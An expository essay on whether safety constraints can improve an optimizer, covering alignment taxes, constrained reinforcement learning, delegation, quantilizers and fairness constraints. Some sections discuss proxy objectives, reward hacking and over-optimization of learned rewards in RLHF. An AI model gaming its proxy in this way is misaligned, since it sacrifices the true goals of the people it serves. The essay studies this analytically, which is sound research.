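# Can a Safety Constraint Raise the Performance of an Ideal Optimizer?

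## What counts as a constraint, an ideal optimizer and an alignment tax

An optimizer picks the option from a set that scores best on some measure. Examples include a chess engine choosing a move and a training algorithm that adjusts an AI model until its answers score well. Safety rules usually remove options. If an optimizer always finds the best available option, removing some can lower its score or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it, because every remaining option was already available.

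AI developers nevertheless report that safety training improved their models. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, reports that larger language models (systems that produce text by predicting what comes next) did better on most standard tests after they were trained to be helpful and harmless. Many researchers call such a gain a negative alignment tax. It contradicts the argument about perfect choosers only if a perfect chooser produced the trained model, the training only removed options, nobody else behaved differently because those options were removed, and "better" has the same meaning in the argument and the report and is measured against the same alternative. Whether those conditions hold depends a good deal on definitions.

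### A route planner that may not use certain roads

For software that guides a delivery van across a city, a *policy* is a rule that specifies what the software does in every situation it may meet, such as which turn to recommend at each junction, at each hour, after each traffic report. A single route is not a policy because it doesn't specify what to do if a lorry blocks a bridge. The *policy set*, written Π, contains all the policies the planner may choose from. An *objective* gives each policy π a score J(π). Here the score could be the average delivery time, with shorter times counting as better.

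The delivery company wants parcels to arrive quickly and intact. That is the *true objective*, the measure of performance that matters to the developer or user. The planner must use a measure it can compute, perhaps driving time estimated from speed limits. That is the *proxy objective*, and where the two differ, the planner can score well but deliver late. For a language model, the true objective might be correct and useful answers, and the proxy might be scores from human raters or a grading program.

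An *ideal optimizer* always finds the highest-scoring policy in its policy set. Its search uses no resources, such as computing time or fuel for trial runs, and it never misjudges a policy's score. Only the search is ideal, so an ideal planner with a bad proxy will find the policy that scores best on that proxy. Real planners are *limited optimizers*. They examine only part of the policy set, such as twenty candidate routes, or judge policies from limited data, such as last month's traffic.

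A *safety constraint* is a rule that removes policies from the policy set because someone judges them unsafe. Suppose the city bans vans from the streets beside schools. The best policy overall averages 16 minutes but uses one of those streets, and the best permitted policy averages 18, so the ban adds two minutes to an ideal planner's average. If the 16-minute policy had already avoided those streets, the ban would not have changed the average.

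A limited planner can do better under the ban. Suppose that without it, most of the planner's twenty candidates use side streets, and the best policy it finds averages 21 minutes. With many of those side streets banned, more of its candidates use main roads, and it finds the 18-minute policy. The ban saves three minutes, even though the 18-minute policy was already available.

In this strict sense, a constraint only removes policies. Most safety training of language models does more than that. Bai and colleagues used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a second model is trained to predict which answer they will prefer, and training steers the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. The raters picked the more helpful answer in one set of conversations and the more harmful answer in another. The training therefore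 added information about what users want as well as what to avoid, so a better score afterwards could be due entirely to the helpfulness data.

OpenAI's safe-completions method, introduced with its GPT-5 models, comes closer to the definition. The company's older training taught a model to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either comply or refuse. Safe-completions focuses training on the answer rather than the user's intent, and aims for the most helpful answer that a written safety policy allows, so it has an objective, helpfulness, and a constraint, the policy. But the constraint describes the aim of training. The model learns to meet that aim, fully or partly, from examples, so the whole procedure is a limited search.

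### The tax and its sign

The *alignment tax* is the performance, money or time that a developer loses by making a system safe, relative to a stated alternative. An early version of the idea covered only performance. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) tested the worry that aligned models might be weaker than raw ones by running the same models with and without an instruction to act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

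Jan Leike, who then led safety work at OpenAI, broadened the term to cover any loss of performance, extra resources or added time involved in aligning a system. Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, divides these into performance taxes, development taxes and time-to-deployment taxes. Development taxes are the researchers' time, computation and pay for people who give feedback that the work requires. Leike roughly guessed that InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, cost between 5 and 20 per cent as much to develop as GPT-3. Time-to-deployment taxes are the time it takes to turn a finished pretrained model (one trained only to predict text from a large body of writing) into a version aligned well enough to release. This took about nine months for GPT-3 and had fallen to about three months by the time Leike wrote.

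Performance taxes are the alignment taxes that matter for whether a constraint can make an optimizer do better. If the pretrained model performs at level Z on some capability and the aligned version performs at a lower level Z′, there is a performance tax on that capability. If Z′ is higher than Z, the tax is negative. The tax is measured separately for each capability, so a model may get worse at translation and better at following instructions, and an overall figure depends on how much weight each skill gets. Refusals also count towards the tax. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 launched with restrictions that interfered with some legitimate uses, and Leike treats this as a performance tax. The rival products Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had fewer restrictions and attracted more users, though he cautions that they also differed from DALL·E 2 in other ways.

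Whether a constraint raises or lowers performance matters because competing developers will adopt one that improves their product without being pressured, but have a reason to skip one that makes it worse unless their rivals must accept the same loss. Leike thought even a 10 per cent performance tax might be prohibitive in a market where customers can easily switch suppliers.

Benchmark scores are a poor guide to how much a given loss is worth, and Leike suggests converting it into computation. If the aligned model needs T per cent more computation at the time of answering to climb back from Z′ to Z, the tax is T per cent. A model that must always draw two answers and keep the better one pays 100 per cent. A model that must draw four answers on a tenth of its tasks, and one on the rest, uses 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 times the original computation, a tax of 30 per cent. (Leike's post puts it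 at 40 per cent, which leaves in the one answer that the model would have drawn anyway.)

Later definitions are more formal. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) takes the pretrained model's score on a suite of general tests and subtracts the score of the safety-trained model:

tax = Φ(pretrained model) − Φ(safety-trained model)

where Φ is the test score, so that a negative number means a gain. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, adds a condition that the subtraction lacks. The tax is the capability lost in bringing a model from a stated starting point to a fixed safety target. Without the target, a developer could lower the tax simply by training for less safety, and two taxes measured at different levels of safety would tell little about which method is cheaper.

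Under one recent definition, the tax cannot be negative. In *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, Young (2026) objects that researchers have used the term loosely for any loss of capability, and proposes a geometric definition instead. A model's internal state is a point in a space of many dimensions, and Young assumes that one direction in this space corresponds to safety and others to particular capabilities. The tax rate is the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto the space spanned by the capability directions. It is 0 when safety is at right angles to every capability and 1 when safety lies entirely within the capability space. Young takes a rate of 1 to mean that any gain in safety requires a loss of capability. This seems too strong, because squaring removes the sign. When the safety direction coincides with a single capability direction, Young's formula makes the change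 in safety equal to the change in capability, so the two rise together. A high rate therefore indicates that safety and capability are hard to change separately, but not whether increasing safety lowers or raises capability.

Changing the *baseline*, the system used for comparison, is the easiest way to flip the sign. The constrained route planner, which averages 18 minutes, beats a driver with no map who averages 25 but loses to the unconstrained ideal planner, which averages 16.

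AI developers use quite different baselines. Bai and colleagues compare their assistants with the raw models, which is a lenient test because raw models have not been trained to follow instructions and are awkward to use for that reason alone. OpenAI compares its safe-completions with refusal training, so both systems have had safety training. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, hold computation equal. One model spends 5 per cent of its training data on beneficial behaviour such as truthfulness and caution, and the other spends that share on ordinary training. Unlike the comparison with a raw model, this one accounts for what the displaced ordinary training would have contributed. None of these baselines isolates the effect of a prohibition, which would need a model with the same helpfulness training and the same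 computation but no prohibitions.

### Three claims that share the name

People who say that alignment has a negative tax may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The most modest claim is that applying a safety method to a given model makes it both safer and more capable. Experiments can test this directly, and the developers' reports are claims of this sort.

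A much stronger claim is that the best safe system a developer could build outperforms the best unsafe one they could build with the same resources. Comparing a model before and after safety training cannot settle this, because the earlier model is seldom the best unsafe system available. With RLHF, for example, a developer could keep the feedback that rewards helpful answers, drop the feedback that penalizes harmful ones, and perhaps produce an unsafe assistant more capable than either model in the original comparison. In that case, the safety method would have improved the raw model, but the best unsafe system would still perform better.

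The bolder claim, even if true, would not show that constraints help an ideal optimizer. Suppose again that the fastest policy in the whole city happens to avoid the schools. The best safe policy then beats the best unsafe one, but an ideal planner would have picked that policy without the ban, so the ban does not improve its performance. A ban can raise performance only if the optimizer was doing worse than its policy set allowed, or if the ban changed something besides the policy set.

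The remaining claim is that safe AI is easier to build than dangerous AI, and so will probably arrive first. This claim is about effort and time across the whole field, so it is closer to Leike's development and time-to-deployment taxes than to any test score. It could be false even if every safety method in use improved today's models and so had a negative performance tax. The same feedback training that makes an assistant polite and useful can make a scam-writing program more persuasive, if the raters reward persuasion. Better assistants also bring in revenue, which pays for more powerful models that the method may no longer be able to make safe.

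## Why removing options cannot raise the best attainable score

The claim that a ban cannot help an ideal planner has a short proof. Let S be the part of the policy set Π that a safety constraint leaves in place, and let J be the score, as before. The *subset argument* concludes that

max J(π) over S ≤ max J(π) over Π.

If s is the best policy in S, then J(s) is the best score in S. Since s also belongs to Π, the best score in Π is at least J(s). The proof doesn't depend on what the policies are or what J measures, so it applies to chatbot answers as well as van routes.

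The two scores are equal exactly when S still contains one of the best policies in Π. The number of policies a constraint removes is therefore a poor guide to how much it lowers the best attainable score. A constraint can remove a million bad policies without lowering the score, but removing a single policy can lower it greatly if that policy was much better than all the others.

Mathematicians who work on hard scheduling and routing problems use the same inequality in the other direction. They drop an awkward constraint and solve the easier problem, called a *relaxation*. No solution to the original problem can score higher than the best solution to the relaxation. If that solution also obeys the dropped constraint, it is optimal for the original problem too.

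### Limits on expected harm

Many safety rules limit how often something bad may happen instead of listing forbidden policies. The usual model for such rules is the constrained Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds one or more costs and limits how large they may be on average. Altman analysed this version with linear programming in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*.

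Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, write the problem as

maximize V₀(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ r₀(sₜ, aₜ) ], subject to Vᵢ(π) ≥ cᵢ for i = 1, …, m.

Here r₀ is the reward for the task, sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at time t, E is the average over possible outcomes, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Each Vᵢ is a similar sum, with reward rᵢ, for another requirement, such as staying inside a safe region or not running out of battery, and cᵢ is the lowest acceptable value of Vᵢ. A cap of d on harm can be written by making rᵢ minus the harm and cᵢ equal to −d. V₀ corresponds to J, and S contains the policies that satisfy all m requirements.

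McMahan's *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* also covers limits stricter than a cap on the average. Chance constraints cap the probability of exceeding a cost budget, and almost-sure constraints require the agent to stay within the budget with probability 1. Each allows only a subset of Π, so the subset argument still applies.

In a simple example, an agent has two policies available. Policy A earns an average reward of 10 and causes harm with probability 0.2. Policy B earns 8 and never causes harm. The agent may also choose randomly between them at the start, following A with probability q and B otherwise. Its average reward is then 10q + 8(1 − q) = 8 + 2q, and its probability of causing harm is 0.2q.

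A cap of d on the probability of harm requires 0.2q ≤ d, so q can be at most 5d. Following A more often always increases the reward, so an ideal optimizer sets q = 5d and gets 8 + 2(5d) = 8 + 10d. Once d reaches 0.2, the agent can follow A every time, and loosening the cap further has no effect.

| Harm limit d | Probability of following A | Best average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 8.5 |
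| 0.10 | 0.5 | 9 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 10 |

If the agent had to commit to A or B, the best reward would stay at 8 for every limit below 0.2 and then jump to 10. A ban on coin tosses is itself a constraint, and at d = 0.05 it costs half a unit of reward. An agent seldom needs to toss many coins, though. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves, for problems with finitely many states and actions and limits on long-run average costs, that an agent under K limits never needs to randomize in more than K states. (The proof also assumes that every fixed way of acting eventually settles into a single group of recurring states.)

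Mixing policies also determines how the best reward falls as a limit on harm tightens. Paternain and colleagues take the best policies under two different limits and show that some third policy visits each combination of state and action as often as a mixture of the two would. Its reward and harm are therefore weighted averages of theirs. With an equal mixture, the third policy meets a limit halfway between the two, so the best reward under that limit is at least halfway between their rewards. Each equal step of tightening therefore lowers the best reward by at least as much as the step before.

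Suppose a policy C becomes available that earns 9.5 with harm probability 0.1. The best reward is then 8 + 15d for limits d up to 0.1, and 9 + 5d for limits from 0.1 to 0.2. Tightening the limit from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers the best reward by 0.5, and tightening it from 0.1 to zero lowers it by another 1.5. Plotted against d, the best reward forms two straight segments that meet at a corner. MOSEK's *Sensitivity Analysis*, part of the documentation for a commercial optimization program, gives the same shape, straight segments joined at corners, for linear programs in general.

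### The price of a limit

The *shadow price* of a limit is the gain in the best attainable reward per unit of loosening. With only policies A and B, it is 10 for any limit below 0.2 and zero for any limit above. Since the limit is a probability, percentage points are a more natural unit. Below 0.2, each extra percentage point of permitted harm raises the best attainable reward by 0.1. At exactly 0.2, the shadow price depends on the direction, because tightening the limit lowers the best attainable reward by 10 per unit and loosening it gains nothing.

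The same number results if the developer replaces the limit with a penalty for harm. With a penalty of λ per unit of harm probability, A is worth 10 − 0.2λ and B is still worth 8, so the two are equal when λ = 10. An ideal optimizer always follows A if λ is lower than that and always follows B if it is higher. Mathematicians call the penalty that reproduces a limit its Lagrange multiplier. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, show that under standard conditions the multiplier equals the rate at which the best value changes with the limit, wherever that rate exists, and that it is zero when the best solution does not reach the limit. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats the multiplier as a measure of how hard a safety requirement is to satisfy.

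Paternain and colleagues prove that limits and penalties produce the same set of best trade-offs, provided that rewards are bounded and some policy meets every limit with some margin. They also warn that the penalty has no straightforward relation to the behaviour it produces. In the two-policy case, raising the penalty from 1 to 9 leaves the harm at 0.2, but raising it from 9 to 11 reduces the harm to zero.

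A shadow price of this kind is never negative, because loosening a limit enlarges S and, by the subset argument, the best score in a larger set cannot be lower. Changing a rule that requires an exact amount, however, can raise or lower the best score. If a developer changes "refuse exactly 5 per cent of requests" to "refuse exactly 6 per cent", neither set of allowed policies contains the other, so the subset argument does not apply. Boyd and Vandenberghe's multipliers for exact requirements can therefore have either sign.

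The rate at which loosening the limit raises the best reward, measured at one limit, also bounds the best reward at other limits. Loosening the limit raises the best reward by at most this rate times the change in the limit, and tightening lowers it by at least that much. With policies A, B and C and a limit of 0.15, the rate is 5 and the best reward is 9.75. Tightening the limit to 0.05 must therefore lower the best reward by at least 0.5. The actual drop is 1, because the rate rises to 15 as the limit tightens. So a low rate at the current limit is weak evidence that a much stricter limit would reduce the best reward only slightly.

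The shadow price is not necessarily the most anyone should pay for a looser limit, because it already allows for costs included in the objective. *The Precise Management Meaning of a Shadow Price* makes this point about business planning. If A's reward of 10 is what remains after compensating the people it harms, the shadow price is also net of that compensation, and subtracting the compensation again would count it twice.

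### Four premises

The inequality is a theorem about sets. Applying it to two AI systems, one with a safety constraint and one without, requires four premises.

1. **One objective scores both systems.** The same J appears on both sides of the inequality. If the optimizer pursues a proxy objective and its user judges the result by the true objective, the unconstrained system can come out behind.
2. **The optimizer finds the best policy in its set.** A limited optimizer may settle for a poor policy in Π and do better when it has fewer to search.
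3. **A policy's value does not depend on which set it came from.** J(π) is a function of the policy alone. Suppose customers avoid any company that is free to use policy A. With A banned, B might earn 11 instead of 8.
4. **The constraint adds no information, data or computing power.** If the list of school streets also tells the planner where traffic jams form at three o'clock, the planner can follow policies that it could not have followed before. S is then no longer a subset of Π.

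Only the system without the constraint has to be ideal. If it finds the best policy in Π, no policy from S can score higher, however that policy was chosen. Finding the best policy under a limit can be very hard. McMahan gives an approximation algorithm for a broad class of limits and shows that its guarantees are the best possible for an algorithm that runs in reasonable time, unless P = NP (roughly, unless every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve, which most computer scientists doubt). This difficulty doesn't mean that constraints can help an ideal optimizer, because a poor search within S can only lower the constrained system's score.

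When the unconstrained search falls short of the best attainable score and the other premises hold, a constraint can improve the score by at most the shortfall. The limited route planner averaged 21 minutes and the best policy in the city averaged 16, so no ban could have saved it more than five minutes on average. As a search gets closer to ideal, the maximum gain shrinks towards zero.

### The sign and the size of the loss

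The subset argument shows that a constraint cannot raise the best attainable score, but it doesn't show how much the constraint lowers it, if at all. For example, a harm limit of zero might rule out A and leave B, which earns 8. The limit then lowers the best score by 0.01 if A earns 8.01 and by 992 if A earns 1,000. The inequality alone therefore doesn't justify saying that a safe system will be uncompetitive, because a very strong optimizer's loss depends on which options the constraint removes.

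*Against ubiquitous alignment taxes*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, argues that some limits barely reduce an AI's usefulness. Nobody today has much use for an AI that plans billions of years ahead, so forbidding such plans would sacrifice almost nothing. A commenter replied that better planning is valuable all the way from minutes to years, which gives developers a reason to keep extending it. Both can be right, because the effect of a limit depends heavily on where it is set. Allowing slightly more planning time may add almost no value when the limit is a billion years and a lot when it is three months.

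The same post observes that training a language model to follow instructions greatly narrows the text it will produce, and that a much larger share of what remains is useful. That claim is about the average option, whereas the subset argument is about the best one. Suppose a model has 1,000 possible answers to a question, of which 10 are correct, and training removes 950 answers, including one correct one. The share of correct answers rises from 1 per cent to 18 per cent. This greatly helps a system that picks answers at random, but an ideal optimizer was already giving a correct answer, so it gains nothing. The optimizer does slightly worse if the correct answer removed was the clearest of the ten.

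### The exchange about agents "in the limit"

In 2024, LessWrong users disagreed about whether giving an AI system different goals can avoid this argument. The forum's wiki entry *Alignment Tax* describes the best case as "No Tax", in which aligning a system does not reduce its performance. *The case for a negative alignment tax* proposed a better case, in which the properties that make a system aligned also make it more capable. It suggested that, "in the limit", researchers might find a technique that eliminated existential risk from AI and improved capabilities so clearly that every competitor needed it.

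One commenter objected that agents in the limit probably perform worse when aligned to goals other than their own. If an agent has a utility function U (an objective that gives every outcome a score), also aligning it to a second utility function W will make it worse at achieving U. The commenter accepted that current language models are poorly described as having a single consistent goal, but expected this to become the best description eventually. So the authors used "the limit" to mean the best possible alignment technique, while the commenter used it to mean an agent that pursues its goal consistently.

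Judd Rosenblatt, chief executive of AE Studio, replied for the authors that this was why developers should build the utility of others into the agent's own utility function, which would make the alignment goals the agent's goals. He added that such a design might carry a negative tax, because many other social skills may depend on it.

The reply changes the objective. Let u be the policy that scores highest on U, and let m be the policy that scores highest on U + wW, where w is the positive weight that the agent gives to W. No policy beats u on U, so U(m) ≤ U(u). Making W part of the agent's own goals doesn't affect that step, because the step doesn't depend on why the agent chose m. The loss does have a ceiling. Since m is best on the combined objective, U(m) + wW(m) ≥ U(u) + wW(u), which rearranges to

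U(u) − U(m) ≤ w[W(m) − W(u)].

The agent gives up at most w units of U for each unit of W it gains. In the earlier case, suppose U is the reward, W is −20 times the probability of harm, and w is 1. Policy A then scores 10 on U and −4 on W, while policy B scores 8 on U and 0 on W. On the combined objective, A scores 6 and B scores 8, so the agent prefers B, which lowers its score on U from 10 to 8.

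The agent with the combined objective does better when scored on U + wW. But the other agent was never pursuing that measure, so we can't use the comparison to judge the effect of removing options. If the developer wanted U + wW all along, then U was a faulty proxy, and the single-objective premise fails. The commenter also slightly overstated the point. An agent that cares about W as well is no better at U, but it need not be worse, because the same policy may be best for both.

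Rosenblatt's point about social skills is more interesting, but it concerns optimizers that fall short of the ideal. An ideal optimizer of U can choose a policy that predicts other people accurately and treats them well whenever doing so raises U, without giving any weight to W. Concern for others could still help if the search for policies is limited and training finds socially skilled ones more easily in agents that have this concern. It could also help if people react to an agent's goals as well as its behaviour, and deal more generously with an agent because they know it cares.

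Another commenter defended zero as the minimum alignment tax, using the example of an agent that thinks through the consequences of an action before taking it. Checking ethical consequences as well as practical ones takes slightly longer, so using the technique for alignment slightly reduces performance, even if thinking ahead improves capabilities. Rosenblatt answered that some techniques improve both by their nature, and that a developer might have to adopt one "even as greedy capitalists". But a technique that a purely commercial developer would adopt is also available to a developer who ignores safety, so the best unconstrained system would include it too. Adopting such a technique would still be good for safety and could greatly improve on today's models.

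The post expresses a broader hope that some techniques will shift the whole trade-off between capability and alignment. An ideal optimizer choosing between A and B already achieves the best trade-off, 8 + 10d, so only a new policy can improve on it. If someone discovered a policy that earned 11 and caused no harm, an ideal optimizer would choose it with or without the limit, and the tax would be zero.

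## Constraints on an optimizer given the wrong objective

Suppose an ideal optimizer chooses among three policies, and the developer can give it only a proxy objective.

| Policy | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 20 |
| Y | 90 | 85 |
| Z | 60 | 60 |

Without a constraint, the optimizer picks X. If the developer bans X, it picks Y, which lowers the proxy score by 10 and raises the true score by 65. The subset argument still holds for the proxy score but not for the true score, because the single-objective premise fails.

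The gain depends on which policies the developer bans. Banning only Y or only Z changes nothing. Banning both X and Y leaves Z, which is still much better than X but 25 points worse than Y. No ban can raise the true score by more than 65 points, because no policy in the set has a true score above 85.

When the proxy is faulty, a ban can help only if the policy that the proxy ranks highest is worse than another available policy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overstates every true score by the same amount. It still ranks the options correctly, so an ideal optimizer already makes the best choice. But optimizers given a faulty proxy tend to choose worse policies, because an option that the proxy greatly overrates is likely to rank first. This is one form of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it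 becomes a target. AI researchers usually call the result reward hacking or over-optimization.

### Capping a biased expert

Economists have studied a closely related problem, called delegation, for decades. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (2018) describes Bengt Holmström's model as one in which a principal gives an agent an optimization problem over an interval. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) analyses a principal who faces an informed but biased agent and can't make payments depend on the agent's decision. The principal can only commit to a set of permitted decisions and let the agent choose its favourite.

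Suppose a company must decide how much to spend on a project. The right amount in millions of dollars, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Only the engineer in charge knows θ, and she would like to spend θ + b, where b is her bias. The company's loss is the squared difference between what she spends and θ, and hers is the squared difference between what she spends and θ + b.

Without a limit, she spends θ + b and the company always loses b². With a cap of c, she spends θ + b if that is below c, which happens when θ < c − b, and otherwise spends c. The company's average loss is then

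L(c) = b²(c − b) + ∫ (c − θ)² dθ, with the integral running from c − b to 1,

which works out as

L(c) = b²(c − b) + [(1 − c)³ + b³]/3.

The slope of this function is b² − (1 − c)², which is zero at c = 1 − b. The loss is lowest at this cap, where it averages b² − 4b³/3. This cap is best because, when the engineer hits it, the company can infer only that θ lies between 1 − 2b and 1, and 1 − b is the midpoint of that range.

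| Bias b | Best cap | Loss without a cap | Loss with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.0087 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The engineer is an ideal optimizer here because she knows θ exactly and always picks her favourite permitted amount. By her own measure the cap can only hurt. With b = 0.3, it raises her average loss from zero to 0.072 but cuts the company's loss by 40 per cent. At b = 0.5 the cap is so low that she always spends exactly 0.5, which is what the company would have spent without asking her. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) reports the same cut-off in an example with two decisions, where a bias of one half or more eliminates all discretion if the principal sets a separate limit for each.

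To set the best cap, the company must know b but doesn't need to know θ. Even a rough estimate of b is useful. With b = 0.3, any cap between 0.4 and 1.3 is better than none. For biases up to a third, a cap of 1 minus the company's estimate of b reduces the loss as long as the estimate is above zero and less than twice the true bias. A company that greatly overestimates b does worse than one that sets no cap. If b is 0.1 and the company sets the cap at 0.5, its average loss is 0.046, compared with 0.010 without a cap.

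Alonso and Matouschek (2007), in *Relational delegation*, find that for small biases a simple cap is the best rule under any smooth distribution of θ, not only a uniform one. *Random Cap* (2026) finds that a cap drawn at random gives the best guaranteed payoff against an adversary, assuming squared losses and a constant bias. If the bias varies with the state of the world, the principal may need random lower limits as well. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* cites a result that choosing which decisions to permit is computationally hard in general, though a simple threshold comes within a factor of two of the best rule when the agent's bias has a particular form.

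### Objectives that leave things out

The engineer's bias is a single number, but the error in an AI system's proxy is more likely to be that it leaves out things people care about. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares AI designers with people who draft contracts, since neither can write down everything they want.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world with several attributes, all of which a person values. Resources are limited, so increasing one attribute eventually means reducing another. A robot receives a proxy objective that includes only some of these attributes. In their example, the designer of a system that recommends videos or posts cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed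 100.

For example, suppose that revenue and engagement start at 2, diversity and well-being start at 6, and nothing can fall below zero. If the proxy is revenue plus engagement, an ideal optimizer pushes both to about 7.1 and the other two to zero. The proxy rises from 4 to 14.1, but true utility falls from 16 to 14.1. Suppose instead that the designer forbids any change to diversity and well-being. The optimizer can then raise revenue and engagement to only about 3.7 each, so the proxy reaches 7.5, roughly half its value without the rule. True utility rises to 19.5, out of a possible 20.

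The damage in this example is mild because no attribute can go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers worse cases. It assumes that utility rises with every attribute and that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Under these assumptions, optimizing any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually brings true utility to or below any given level, however low, provided that some attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough.

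They also prove that the kind of freeze used above works in general. If the robot leaves every attribute missing from the proxy unchanged, and the proxy values the included attributes correctly when the others stay fixed, each gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. They acknowledge that this is difficult, because the designer has to stop the robot from affecting a large and mostly unknown set of attributes. A designer who could list them all could put them in the proxy. Research on the idea has therefore tried to limit a system's overall effect on the world. The paper's other remedy is for the person to update the proxy repeatedly as the world changes. Combining these updates with the freeze is shown to lead to the best possible state under some further assumptions.

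### Quantilizers

A developer who can't say what the proxy leaves out can still limit how hard the system pursues the proxy. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design called a quantilizer. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system that tries to win money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over plans, such as the plans that human traders might try, and ranks them by the proxy. It then picks at random from the top fraction q, whereas a maximizer would pick the highest-ranked plan.

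Suppose a trader has 1,000 equally likely plans. One of them makes the most money by crashing the market, which does 1,000 units of harm, and the others do no harm. A maximizer chooses the crash every time. A trader who picks at random does 1 unit of harm on average. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random among the top 100 plans, so it causes a crash one time in a hundred and does 10 units of harm on average. A quantilizer never makes a plan more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so its average harm is at most 1/q times the base level.

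A quantilizer can be described as an ideal optimizer under a constraint, though it may look like a deliberately poor one. If a rule forbids making any plan more than ten times as likely as it is in the base distribution, an optimizer gets the highest expected proxy score by sampling from the top tenth of that distribution, ranked by the proxy, as a quantilizer does.

The guarantee assumes that harm is never negative and that the base distribution is fairly safe. It also weakens with repeated use. Three choices in a row, each with q = 0.1, can make a harmful sequence up to 1,000 times as likely as it was under the base distribution. The rule restricts excellent plans as much as disastrous ones. If human traders would think of an excellent plan one time in a million, this quantilizer chooses it at most one time in 100,000.

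### Fairness rules that repair biased data

In one case from machine learning, a constraint recovers the best policy exactly. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) studies programs that learn to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, from records that misrepresent a disadvantaged group. The proxy is accuracy on the records, and the true objective is accuracy on the actual population.

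For example, this group, B, might have 180 applicants. The best available rule approves 90 of them, of whom 60 would repay, and rejects 90, of whom 30 would repay. It is right about 120 of the 180. But the records omit two thirds of the people in B who repaid, so among the applicants that the best rule would approve, they include 20 who repaid and 30 who defaulted. A program that minimizes errors on these records will therefore reject everyone in B and be right about only 90 of the 180.

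A fairness rule called Equal Opportunity would require the program to approve the same share of good borrowers in both groups. If the program still rejected everyone in B, it would also have to reject every good borrower in group A. Suppose A has 360 applicants, similar to those in B but with complete records. Rejecting everyone in A causes 60 more errors than the best rule does, while rejecting everyone in B avoids only 10 errors on the records. The program therefore returns to the best rule for both groups. It makes 10 more errors on the biased records than it did without the fairness rule, but 30 fewer on the actual population.

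Blum and Stangl prove that this works whenever the records satisfy certain inequalities. If some good borrowers from B are missing but no labels are wrong, the condition is

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β − η] > 0,

where r is B's share of the population, η is the error rate of the best rule, and β is the chance that a good borrower from B stays in the records. In the example r, η and β are all one third, and the left side is 5/27. They also allow for records that wrongly list some good borrowers as bad. When B makes up at most a third of the population and η is below a quarter, recovery succeeds however severe either kind of bias is.

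The result depends on strong assumptions. The best rule must approve the same share of each group and have the same error rate in both, the missing good borrowers must be a random selection, and the data must be unlimited. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to arbitrary data distributions, provided the most accurate rule is fair and, in a technical sense, robust. Other fairness constraints do worse. Demographic Parity, which requires equal approval rates, excludes the best rule even when it never makes a mistake, because the missing records make B look less creditworthy than it is. Equalized Odds, which also requires both groups to have the same rate of wrong approvals, fails when the records contain wrong labels.

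### Learned rewards

In RLHF, the proxy is the model that predicts people's preferences. Developers commonly limit how far training may move the language model's answers from those of the original model, which is a constraint in the strict sense. They measure the distance by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they become more different.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how loose the limit should be. They build on experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who found in 2023 that true reward first rises with the square root of the divergence and later stalls or falls. In the newer paper's model, M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the divergence allowed. The gain in true reward can't exceed

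σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of true rewards across possible answers and p is the share of those answers that suit a given question. Once K passes roughly log(pM), a looser limit can't raise this ceiling any further, and it exposes the system to more of the proxy's mistakes.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a model with 70 billion parameters to supply the "true" rewards and trained proxies with between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on its preferences. Each proxy then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions. The peak true reward rose roughly in line with √log M. This growth is very slow, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, raises √log M by only 40 per cent. The exact form of the growth is less certain than its slowness, because a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. The test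 also used a model's judgements rather than people's.

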